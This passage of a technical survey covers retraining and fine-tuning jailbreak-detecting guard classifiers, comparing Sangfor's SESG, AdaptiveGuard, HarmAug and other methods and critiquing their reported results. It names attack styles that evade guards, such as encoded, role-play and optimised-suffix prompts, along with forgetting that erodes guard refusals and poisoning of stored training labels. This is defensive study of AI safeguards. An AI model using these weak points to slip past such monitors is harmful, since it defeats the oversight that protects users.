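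Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributed the problem to the exponential shape of the loss. They replaced it with a loss that falls like 1/m^α for large m, where α is now a constant that sets how fast it falls. An example with weight w then needs a value of m that is w^(1/α) times as large to reach the same loss. The weight therefore keeps its effect as m grows, whereas under the exponential loss it only adds a fixed amount to m. On image data, their loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over the weighted standard loss. The weights in their theory are hard to take as practical advice, though, because for α = 1 they are the cube of the class ratio, which is 64 billion when the ratio is 4,000 to 1.

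Changing the example weights during training doesn't solve the problem either. Zhai and colleagues studied methods that keep raising the weight of the examples the model gets most wrong. For linear models and very wide networks with a squared loss, these methods give results close to those of unweighted training. A penalty on large parameters can prevent this, but only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Byrd and Lipton also found that such a penalty restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

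Most guard models train for far fewer than 1,000 passes through the data. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to recognise paraphrases, and networks with extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. People usually train BERT for three or four passes. Sangfor trains for one and a half. Weights therefore still have an effect in practice, but its size depends on when training stops, so a team has to choose the weight and the length of training together, using held-out examples. Heavy oversampling may also lose its effect sooner than these experiments suggest. At a factor of 444, the classifier has seen each of the fifty prompts about 44 times by the time it is a tenth of the way through the data. By then it probably fits them, so their loss is near zero and adds little to training even when multiplied by 444.

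In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), oversampling the rarer class clearly helped several older methods based on word statistics, but barely changed the results of the language models Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2. The language models may have had less room to improve.

In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, removing examples had a lasting effect but weighting them did not. When they discarded part of one class, their networks favoured the other, and weighting the loss to compensate didn't restore the balance. Large networks seem to respond more to which examples are present than to how heavily each one is weighted. The experiment by Peng and colleagues is consistent with this, because its gain came from a larger number of distinct attacks, not from longer training. For a team that has to choose, adding more varied examples is a better first step than raising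 weights.

Activation probes are an exception, since they have few parameters and usually can't fit every example. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied a similar case, in which only the last layer of a network is open to retraining. Let δ be the number of inputs to that layer divided by the number of training examples, and π the share of the rarer class. For a squared loss and normally distributed data, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

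(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] × δ / (2π − δ)

The first term is the ordinary class ratio. With π and δ both at 0.2, the class ratio is 4 but the best weight is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight equalises the errors. A probe with 4,000 inputs therefore needs more than 200,000 examples for weighting to fully correct the imbalance when 1% of examples are harmful. Undersampling did worse than weighting here because it leaves fewer examples to fit the same number of parameters.

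### Correcting the scores

Resampling changes the harmful share in the training data, so the scores need the same Bayes correction as after a change in p(y). If a team keeps all harmful examples but only a random fraction r of the benign ones, the correction is:

log odds in the full data = log odds from the score + log r

If the team kept one benign example in ten, log r is −2.3, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.47. Likewise, if it counted every harmful example w times, it must subtract log w. In logistic regression, only the constant term needs correcting. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves that the other coefficients stay unbiased in large samples, and that this correction gives more precise estimates than weighting the examples that remain.

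Moving the threshold has the same effect as this correction, so resampling just to correct class imbalance may be unnecessary. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* compared undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, in logistic regression models for medical risk. With all three methods, the models strongly overestimated the probability of the rarer class without any gain in AUC, and moving the threshold gave a similar balance of errors. The result may not fully apply to large networks, because they also learn their own features, which may depend on the mix of examples. But moving a threshold takes almost no effort, so a team should try it first.

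Some teams keep difficult benign examples more often than easy ones, so the sampling rate r varies with the input x. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) handles this by adding −log r(x) to the model's log odds during training. The model then learns the odds for the full data and needs no correction afterwards.

None of these formulas works for synthetic examples. They assume that resampling changes only the share of harmful examples, p(y), and not what those examples look like. SMOTE violates this assumption, and in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) the correction failed to improve the calibration of tree-based models trained with it. Using a language model to expand thirty jailbreaks into 4,000 violates it at least as badly. The remedy is to recalibrate on real labelled inputs. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from scores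 to observed frequencies, worked in the 2026 paper. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the scores, is riskier. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) found it generally a poor choice and got better results by converting the scores to log odds first. This makes sense because undersampling shifts log odds by a constant, which a logistic regression on log odds can represent exactly.

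An operator that only needs a fixed false positive rate can skip calibration. It can run the new classifier on 10,000 ordinary benign prompts and set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which gives a false positive rate of about 0.1%.

### Pooled retraining at Sangfor

Since April 2026, Sangfor has updated its classifier mainly through a system called Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails (SESG). Ming and colleagues describe how SESG retrains the classifier after a missed threat, with people involved only at the start and when the system fails.

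Each update starts with at least 30 examples and a written description of the threat. For a new attack style, staff collect these themselves. For a new kind of harmful content, SESG also searches the traffic for inputs that are far from the training data in meaning, even if their wording looks ordinary. It turns each conversation x into a vector φ(x) that represents its content and computes a novelty score:

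s(x) = (1/k) Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′))]

The sum runs over the k = 10 training examples x′ closest to x, so the score is x's average distance to them. SESG computes the same score for every training example against the rest and uses the 99th percentile as its threshold. About 1% of familiar traffic, or 10,000 conversations in a million, will therefore exceed it too. To reduce these, SESG groups the conversations it has selected and passes on only groups of 30 or more, so an attack that someone tries only twenty times may never reach staff. Staff then decide whether each group is a new harm, a new harmless use or noise.

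Language models then write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half benign. For an attack style, they derive rewriting rules from the observed cases and apply them to plain requests from a pool of more than 100,000 that are already labelled. The requests cover ten categories of harm, so the classifier can't mistake the topic for the style. For a new kind of content, the models imitate the observed cases, and all the benign examples are on the same topic as those cases. Another step checks the labels with instructions written for that threat, because asking only whether a text is harmful tends to produce the same verdict for a betting guide and a warning against gambling.

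Next, SESG selects the examples that the deployed classifier can still learn from. It runs the classifier eight times on each one, with some randomness in the output. An example counts as hard if the classifier is wrong at least once or if its average confidence is 0.8 or lower. SESG keeps all the hard examples. It also adds easy ones, up to half as many as there are hard ones for the label that the classifier handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label.

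Ming and colleagues call this rebalancing, though the easy examples only reduce the skew towards the classifier's mistakes and don't make the labels equal in number. In the role-play update, where the deployed classifier blocked too much, the published set sizes imply that SESG kept about 1,380 benign examples and 860 harmful ones.

SESG then trains a new classifier on everything it has kept from all updates so far. The paper's overview gives the deployed classifier as the starting point, but according to its training section and experimental details, each round starts from the base model, Qwen3-1.7B. This makes it pooled retraining, and a failed update doesn't carry over into the next round. If the pool also includes Sangfor's original 200,000 records, as the steady benchmark scores suggest, the 2,740 gambling examples made up about 1.3% of it. The classifier still learned them well, apparently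 without any extra weight, so a few thousand varied examples may not need the 10% in the earlier calculation.

The F1 score decides what happens to the new classifier:

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| F1 below 90 on the new threat | Generate new data |
| F1 of at least 95, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points | Release |
| Anything else | Further training by reinforcement learning |

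In the reinforcement learning stage, the classifier answers each prompt several times. It is rewarded for correct labels and penalised more for missed attacks than for false alarms. After a second failure, the threat goes to staff. The five-point limit applies only between consecutive versions, so small losses could in principle add up over many updates.

### Results over six updates

Ming and colleagues report six of these updates in detail. The table gives F1 on the test set for each threat:

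| Threat | Original classifier | After its own update | After all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier kept almost all of its earlier performance. Its scores also rose on five of six public benchmarks and fell by only 0.2 points on the sixth. The same process worked on three other base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

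An update took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff work on the examples and the description and six hours of training on eight H100 processors. The classical Chinese and role-play attacks needed reinforcement learning, which added about eight hours. Reinforcement learning raised F1 from 92.7 to 96.7 on classical Chinese and from 93.5 to 98.4 on role play, but lowered it from 73.2 to 68.7 on mathematical symbols, which SESG had not yet trained on. Between April and June, SESG dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples were also weak in that language.

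These are a vendor's results for its own product, and the six main test sets come from its own traffic. Sangfor built them largely from harmful prompts its classifier had missed and harmless ones it had wrongly blocked, which lowers the original scores and exaggerates the improvement. The set for dangerous safety advice has only 184 prompts. Ming and colleagues released the test sets and added three reproduced from published attacks, on which the final classifier had F1 scores between 92.4 and 97.1. But those three sets contain no benign prompts, so precision is always 100%, and an F1 of 92.4 means the classifier detected only about 86% of the attacks.

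Ming and colleagues also tested how much the selection of examples contributes, by training on different parts of the same 4,000:

| Examples used | Gambling: number | Detection rate | False positive rate | Role play: number | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 4,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% |
| Hard ones only | 2,080 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 1,674 | 89.4% | 3.1% |
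| Hard ones, with SESG's two rates for easy ones swapped | 2,980 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 2,368 | 95.3% | 1.4% |
| SESG's selection | 2,740 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 2,235 | 97.7% | 1.7% |

Training only on the classifier's mistakes clearly makes it worse, but training on all 4,000 examples works about as well as training on SESG's selection. On gambling, the classifier trained on the selection caught seven more attacks out of 357 and raised two fewer false alarms than the one trained on all the examples. On role play, it caught one more attack and raised two more false alarms. Differences this small could easily come from chance. Which easy examples to keep matters only if a team has decided to discard some.

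SESG's selection therefore mostly reduces the amount of training data. After fifteen updates, full batches would add 60,000 examples to the pool, while SESG's selection would add between 30,000 and 42,000. Because training also includes the 200,000 original records, this shortens it only slightly, and the selection requires running the classifier eight times on every example. A smaller team could reasonably skip this step and keep all the examples.

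### Removing one small source

An experiment at 0DIN tested the effect of removing a small source of training data. Silverstein and colleagues trained their 560-million-parameter classifier on 68,935 examples. Of these, 3,426 (5%) were attacks that security researchers had submitted to 0DIN for payment, and the rest came from public datasets. The team then trained the classifier again without the submissions.

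The attack success rate, meaning the share of attacks that the classifier missed, rose from 12.1% to 77.5% on 338 successful attacks from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. The false positive rate fell from 9% to 1% because the second classifier flagged hardly anything. Lowering its threshold would have caught more attacks, so the rise in attack success rate overstates how much worse the classifier became. But AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, also fell, from 0.954 to 0.733. The change in class balance is too small to explain the result. Removing the submissions lowered the harmful share of the training data from 27% to 24%, a shift of only 0.2 in log odds, and the training used class weights anyway.

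Most of the loss was on attacks that add a string of computer-optimised nonsense to a harmful request. Without the submissions, the classifier missed between 85% and 96% of these, depending on the variant. On attacks written in fluent English, which the public data covered well, the miss rate rose only from 11.6% to 31.9%. The small source mattered because it contained a style the large ones lacked.

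This is also a vendor's own result, and it supports the product 0DIN sells. Silverstein and colleagues trained each version only once and measured false positives on only 100 benign prompts. The experiment doesn't test their conclusion that attacks from real researchers provide something synthetic data can't, because they didn't train a version with synthetic attacks of the same style in place of the submissions.

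## Fine-tuning the deployed classifier on new examples

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing classifier, as in Peng and colleagues' guard fine-tuning. Write θ for the classifier's weights, θ₀ for their values in the deployed version and L_new for the average loss on the new examples. Each training step changes the weights by

θ ← θ − η ∇L_new(θ)

where the gradient ∇L_new is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

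Before training, the team sets aside some of the new examples and a larger set of old ones. It then chooses which weights may change, trains for at most a few hundred steps, and scores the classifier on both held-out sets every few steps. It keeps the version that does best on the new attack while staying within the team's limits for older attacks and benign traffic.

When there are few new examples, even a short training run repeats each one many times. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, trained for 200 steps on batches of 16. With only five new examples, the classifier saw each one 640 times. A team can't use the training loss to decide when to stop, because a classifier that has memorised five prompts has a training loss near zero. Performance on held-out examples can help,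 but it is only a rough guide, because if a team holds out ten of its thirty examples, each one accounts for ten percentage points of the score. Synthetic examples can enlarge the held-out set, provided that all the prompts generated from one observed attack go on the same side of the split.

### Which weights to change

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the deployed weights and trains a small addition to them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes the arrangement for one weight matrix W, which becomes

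W′ = W + BA

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a common size in guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, LoRA with r = 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. B usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the deployed classifier, and deleting BA brings that classifier back.

Prompt tuning trains a short series of vectors that the model processes before the text, as if they were extra words, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Balashankar's team used 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, so they trained about 50,000 numbers for a model with 62 billion parameters.

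Training fewer parameters limits how far the classifier can change from the deployed version, which usually reduces overfitting. But prompt tuning can still overfit, because its 50,000 parameters are far more than five examples can determine.

### Five examples of a new rule

Balashankar and colleagues tested all three methods on PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. They fine-tuned it as a safety classifier on examples of existing rules, then gave it five random examples of a new one. In the first dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the classifier rates how good or bad an action is on a five-point scale. Each of five moral rules took a turn as the new one. The table gives F1 on the new rule, in per cent:

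| Training | Harm | Fairness | Betrayal | Degradation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.0 | 24.5 | 23.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 examples | 31.1 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 18.1 | 19.3 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 examples | 31.6 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| LoRA, 5 examples | 32.1 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.1 | 21.3 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 + 100 random old examples | 31.5 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 19.6 | 20.1 |
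| Full fine-tuning, 5 + 100 similar old examples | 35.9 | 34.5 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 + 100 similar old examples | 38.4 | 37.3 | 36.8 | 38.2 | 36.1 |

The second dataset consists of Wikipedia comments, with labels for five kinds of toxicity. Here the measure is AUC:

| Training | Toxic | Obscene | Threat | Insult | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
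| Full fine-tuning, 5 examples | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 examples | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| LoRA, 5 examples | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Full fine-tuning, 5 + 100 similar old examples | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Prompt tuning, 5 + 100 similar old examples | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Full fine-tuning on five examples barely helped on either dataset. Prompt tuning and LoRA helped on the Wikipedia comments, although the researchers write that no method improved on the original classifier with five examples alone. The large gains came from adding 100 old examples that resembled the five new ones, while adding 100 random old examples made little difference.

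The search for similar examples counted the words that two texts share, ignoring very common ones. A more elaborate search based on sentence embeddings did about equally well. The added examples came from data for rules the classifier had already learned, so they probably gave it little new information. More likely, they made it focus on the distinctions that matter near the new cases, since similar situations often had different labels.

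Adding similar examples also made the result depend less on which five examples the team had. When the researchers picked the five closest to the old rules, prompt tuning alone cut the classifier's F1 on the harm rule from 31.0 to 9.0. With 100 similar examples added, F1 was 32.7.

Even the best method raised average F1 on the new moral rules only from 22.9 to 37.4, well below the 53.2 scored by a classifier trained on plenty of data from all five. On familiar data, F1 started at 53.2 and ended between 49.9 and 54.1, so the classifier forgot little. But these rules all concern content rather than attack style. For a new attack style, searching by shared words will at best find old prompts on the same topic, and an encoded prompt may share no words with the old data. In that case, benign counterparts in the new form are a better addition.

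### How a classifier forgets

Nothing in L_new stops the loss on old examples, L_old, from rising. After one small training step, the old loss is approximately

L_old(θ) − η ∇L_old · ∇L_new

A training step that helps with the new attack also improves the classifier on old data if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so that their dot product is positive, and makes it worse if they point in opposite directions. Training on fifty attacks without benign counterparts is a simple example of opposing gradients. Raising the constant b in the classifier's score makes every input score as more harmful, which lowers the loss on the fifty attacks but raises it on all the benign prompts.

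Forgetting is well documented in chat models. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's learned refusal of harmful requests. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports that this can happen even with LoRA. These results may not carry over to classifier updates, because the chat models were learning a new task unrelated to refusing, while an updated classifier continues the same task with new examples.

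In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested guard models for forgetting. They fine-tuned three open models with LoRA, each on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that signal a refusal. The refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% for IBM's Granite Guardian and from 35% to 5% for WildGuard, but rose from 5% to 15% for Meta's LlamaGuard-3.

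These figures are weak evidence about classification. Guard models output labels, and LlamaGuard-3's 5% refusal rate before any fine-tuning suggests that counting refusals misses most of what it does. Alpaca has no harm labels, so the fine-tuning trained the models for a different task. Granite Guardian's result may have a cause other than forgetting, such as a numerical failure. The distance between its average activations for harmful and benign prompts fell to exactly zero, as did their similarity to the original activations. Both would happen if every activation had become zero.

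In a broader test of WildGuard on four public benchmarks, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning, with LlamaGuard-3 as the judge. This supports retesting all the old harm categories after a team adapts a guard model to its own business using text without harm labels.

### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the training:

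L(θ) = (1 − ρ) L_new(θ) + ρ L_replay(θ)

Here L_replay is the loss on a sample of old examples, and ρ is its share of the total weight. With ρ at 0.5, each training step gives old and new examples equal weight. The sample has to include benign traffic as well as attacks, or the false positive rate can rise unnoticed.

With random sampling, much of the training goes to examples that the classifier handles easily. *COPA* (2026) presents an alternative for training a language model to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material a model reads. It gives each stored attack a margin m, which is higher when the model resists the attack more reliably, and samples attacks with a probability that falls exponentially as m rises. If the probability is proportional to e^−m, an attack with a margin of −1 is drawn about 20 times as often as one with a margin of 2. The method also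 balances the sample across attack types, and recalculates the margins before each update because earlier updates have changed them.

The same rule would work for a classifier, using the log odds of the correct label as m. However, mislabelled examples tend to have very low margins, so the classifier would train on them most often. Someone should therefore check the lowest-margin examples before replaying them.

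Attackers can also target the stored examples. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) considers an attacker who can change the stored labels but has no access to the model. A single break-in can affect every later update, because each one uses the stored examples.

### Penalties for changing the classifier

A team may not be allowed to keep old user conversations for replay. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their deployed values:

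L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ₀,i)²

The sum runs over all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i measures how much the old skills depend on weight i. It is the average squared derivative of the log probability of the label with respect to that weight, and the team can calculate it before deleting the old data.

The penalty estimates the damage to old skills by approximating the increase in the old loss, L_old. If training has brought L_old to a minimum, its slope there is zero, so it rises roughly with the square of any small change in the weights. F_i estimates how steeply it rises as weight i changes. This approximation treats each weight separately and becomes unreliable far from θ₀. It can also be too low for a classifier that fits its old examples with near certainty, because the derivatives are then close to zero.

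Hossain and colleagues call EWC incompatible with LoRA because LoRA freezes the original weights. In principle, though, a team could apply EWC's penalty to the entries of BA, which are the changes to those weights.

A third remedy penalises changes in the classifier's scores, whatever happens to the weights. If p₀ is the deployed classifier's score for an input x and p is the new one, the loss becomes

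L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ × average of [p₀ log(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) log((1 − p₀)/(1 − p))]

The term in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the old and new scores are equal. For an input with an old score of 0.02, a rise to 0.03 adds only 0.002, while a rise to 0.30 adds 0.28. The term therefore penalises small adjustments only slightly, but it heavily penalises turning a confident "benign" into a borderline case.

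A penalty for departing from the deployed classifier's scores during fine-tuning needs inputs but no labels, since the deployed classifier supplies the target scores. A team can use ordinary traffic, as long as it leaves out the new attacks, because the deployed classifier gets those wrong and the penalty would preserve the mistake. The penalty also preserves any older mistakes, including false positives on benign traffic.

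Hossain's team designed a related penalty that acts on the activations. At each of several layers, it finds the 32 directions that best separate harmful from benign prompts, then penalises changes along them. The penalty's strength, λ, rises when the gradients of the task and the penalty point in opposite directions, which is when forgetting is most likely. With this penalty, Granite Guardian still refused 75% of the test prompts after fine-tuning, and WildGuard's attack success rate on the four benchmarks was 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning.

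The method used only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 benign ones. In the physical harm category, WildGuard's attack success rate rose from zero to 10%, which the researchers attributed to having too few prompts of that kind. Like replay, the penalty mainly protects performance on the kinds of prompts its examples cover.

A direct comparison of the remedies has to come from another field. *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) trained detectors of attacks on networks of connected devices on 48 sets of conditions, one after another. Averaging the published figures over four kinds of attack gives an F1 of 0.54 with no remedy, 0.61 with EWC and 0.78 with replay. Learning without Forgetting, a form of the penalty on outputs, brought only small gains, possibly because its original version applies the penalty to the new inputs, where the old detector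 may be wrong. Network traffic is very different from text, but in both cases replay should have the advantage of measuring the loss on real old examples instead of approximating it.

### Learning an encoding from 25 examples

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) combined LoRA with replay to update two safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 (8 billion parameters) and a DeBERTa model (435 million parameters). They had trained the DeBERTa model on harm labels and Llama-Guard-3's scores, using a KL term like the one above.

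The new attack set contained 25 pairs of encoded harmful requests and answers. At every training step, the researchers drew examples from both this set and WildGuardMix, the small classifier's original training data. They trained for 200 steps with a LoRA rank of 32 and measured AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, where 1 is perfect.

Before the update, both classifiers scored below 0.5 on the encoded attacks. Afterwards, the small classifier scored above 0.9 on these attacks and stayed above 0.8 on WildGuardMix. Llama-Guard-3 still had difficulty with the attacks, even though its training took about twice as long.

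The experiment shows that a large classifier isn't necessarily easier to update, but the reason is unclear. Both models used the same learning rate and number of training steps, and different settings might have suited Llama-Guard-3 better. It is also unclear what the small classifier learned. The paper's main text doesn't state how many of the 25 pairs the researchers kept for testing, and a classifier tested on its own training examples can succeed by memorising them. The main text also doesn't describe the benign examples in the test, though there must have been some because AUPRC is always 1 without them. If they were in plain text, the classifier could have told them apart from the attacks just by recognising the encoding.

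### Updating on each unfamiliar prompt

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, automated the decision to update. Their classifier is a small GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters, trained on about 19,000 short prompts from Aegis. A detector compares each incoming prompt with this training data. It averages the activations near the end of the model into a vector f(x) and computes the Mahalanobis distance to each class:

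d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

μ_c is the average vector for class c, either safe or unsafe, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary around those averages. The distance works like a number of standard deviations, so a difference counts for more in a direction where the training prompts hardly vary. If a prompt is further from both classes than 99% of the training prompts are, the system treats it as new and updates the classifier with LoRA.

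The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks in ten styles and 954 ordinary prompts. It found 95.5% of the jailbreaks, with a precision of 96.8%. These rates imply that it also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

The test was probably easier than classifying live traffic. The researchers had used a separate set of 17,176 jailbreaks to teach the model to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar input. The training prompts were all under 100 characters, while jailbreak templates tend to be long, so the model may have recognized many of them by length alone.

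To measure how fast the classifier learns, Yang and colleagues kept 50 prompts of each style for testing and trained the classifier on the rest one at a time. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, although the slowest style took 38. LlamaGuard needed a median of four. Two examples were enough for attacks that put every request into the same template, because the classifier can recognise the template. Attacks that encoded the request or translated it into a rare language needed more. Each update took 0.6 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2 seconds and 27 gigabytes for the 8-billion-parameter LlamaGuard.

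The researchers also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning:

| | Median detection rate, new attacks | F1 on ordinary prompts, range over ten styles |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% | 0.848 to 0.856 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.800 to 0.801 |

The conclusion that LoRA forgets less is probably right, but the F1 scores make both methods look better than they are. Of the 954 ordinary prompts, 640 were unsafe and 314 safe. If unsafe counts as the positive class, a classifier that flags every prompt has an F1 of 1,280 / (1,280 + 314), or 0.803. Full fine-tuning may therefore have produced a classifier that blocks nearly everything. LoRA's F1 of 0.852 is better, but a classifier could get that score by catching 90% of the unsafe prompts while wrongly blocking 43% of the safe ones.

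The prompts used for updating and the test prompts in the new styles were all attacks, so a classifier could score 100% by flagging every template and every encoding. In live use, the detector would also pick up harmless prompts in unfamiliar forms, so someone would have to label the prompts before each update.

In a further test, the researchers updated one classifier on all ten styles in turn. It detected 100% of the attacks in each style, or 98% on average if training on a style stopped once detection reached 95%. They take this as a sign that the classifier remembers earlier attacks. But according to their description, they tested each style after its own updates, not after all ten, so the classifier could have forgotten earlier styles by the end.

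The detector misses harmful content that takes an ordinary form. When Ming and colleagues ran the system on Sangfor's data, the detector never flagged the misinformation about territory or the dangerous safety advice, so the system made no updates for either. F1 on the misinformation stayed at 18.8. The detector flagged only 20 to 60% of the examples of the other four threats.

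## Pooled retraining and fine-tuning compared

In a model with only one parameter, pooled retraining and fine-tuning can produce exactly the same result. Suppose each old example has a loss of ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and each new example has a loss of ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. If every new example counts w times, pooled retraining ends at

θ = w n_new / (n_old + w n_new)

With 200,000 old and 50 new examples, θ is 0.00025 for w = 1 and about 0.1 for w = 444.

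Fine-tuning starts from the deployed value, 0, and trains on the new examples alone. Each step covers a fraction η of the remaining distance to 1, so after k steps

θ = 1 − (1 − η)^k

Setting the two expressions equal gives the weight that has the same effect as k steps:

w = (n_old / n_new) × [(1 − η)^−k − 1]

For a step size η of 0.1, the results are:

| Fine-tuning steps | Equivalent weight w | θ | Loss per old example | Loss per new example |
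|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 444 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 2,774 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 7,472 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Convergence | Infinite | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Pooled retraining and fine-tuning can both reach any point between 0 and 1, and in either case lowering the loss on the new examples raises it on the old ones. Fine-tuning with replay leads to the same points. If old examples make up 90% of the weight, it converges to 0.1.

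### Why a second parameter matters

Now suppose the update consists of two numbers, a and b. Raising a increases the score of every input, while raising b increases only the scores of inputs in the form of the new attack. Of the 200,000 old examples, 200 are benign prompts in that form. The loss on an old example is lowest if its score stays the same, and the loss on a new attack is lowest if its score rises by 1.

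Pooled retraining with w = 444 gives a = 0 and b = 0.99. The new attacks score much higher, and ordinary traffic scores the same as before. (The 200 benign prompts in the new form also go up by 0.99, so the team still needs benign counterparts with extra weight.)

Fine-tuning on the fifty attacks alone gives a = b, because each attack's score depends equally on both. At convergence, a and b are each 0.5, so every ordinary input's score rises half as much as an attack's. Stopping early makes both scores' increases smaller but leaves their ratio the same. The fifty attacks can't determine which number should change, because they include no ordinary traffic.

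Replaying old examples during fine-tuning fixes this. If the replayed examples are a representative sample, fine-tuning to convergence gives a = 0, as pooling does, because both minimise the same weighted loss. In this simple model, the starting point doesn't affect the result either. The two methods differ mainly in whether they train on old data.

A penalty on weight changes works only if it treats the two numbers, a and b, differently. A penalty that pulls both equally towards their old values still gives a = b. Elastic weight consolidation would let b change a thousand times as much as a, because only one old example in a thousand depends on b.

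Early stopping has roughly the same effect as an equal pull on all weights. In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) proved that, for linear regression on a long series of tasks, a fixed number of steps per task with a suitable step size does about as well as the best equal pull. According to *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), the match can be made exact by giving each direction in the data its own learning rate. The match is less reliable for classifiers, since *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) gives a case in which the two methods lead to different solutions.

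Karpel and Soudry also prove that an equal pull on all weights can fail when there are fewer examples than weights and the right update changes only a few of them. A penalty matrix with an entry for every pair of weights can in principle prevent forgetting entirely. For quadratic losses, this matrix holds the same information as the old data. But for a classifier with 1.7 billion weights, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁸ entries, so storing the old examples is far easier.

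According to their theory, when a team fine-tunes a classifier on many tasks in turn and the tasks are random draws from one distribution, the best step size falls roughly as ln T / T, where T is the number of tasks. The best step size for 1,000 tasks is about 3% of that for 10. With a constant step size, the latest batches would have too much influence. New attack styles are not random draws, though, and the researchers also describe conditions under which the best step size does not shrink.

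### SESG against AdaptiveGuard

Ming and colleagues made the most direct comparison on safety classifiers. They tested SESG, Sangfor's pooled retraining system, against AdaptiveGuard, which fine-tunes with LoRA. SESG had the higher F1 on all six threats, but AdaptiveGuard's updates were sometimes faster.

Two of the six results say nothing about training, because AdaptiveGuard never updated on the misinformation about territory or the dangerous safety advice. For the other four threats, the researchers gave AdaptiveGuard the entire batch of about 4,000 examples written for SESG, including those its detector had not flagged. The table separates the effect of SESG's pooled retraining from that of the reinforcement learning that sometimes followed it:

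| Threat | AdaptiveGuard | SESG before reinforcement learning | SESG as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 93.6 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
| Role play | 94.5 | 93.5 | 98.4 |
| Gambling | 86.4 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Mathematical symbols | 92.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

SESG's lead on classical Chinese and role play came entirely from reinforcement learning. Before that stage, its classifier scored about one point below AdaptiveGuard. That difference is too small to show that fine-tuning is better, but it doesn't support pooling either. Without reinforcement learning, SESG did better on mathematical symbols and especially on gambling.

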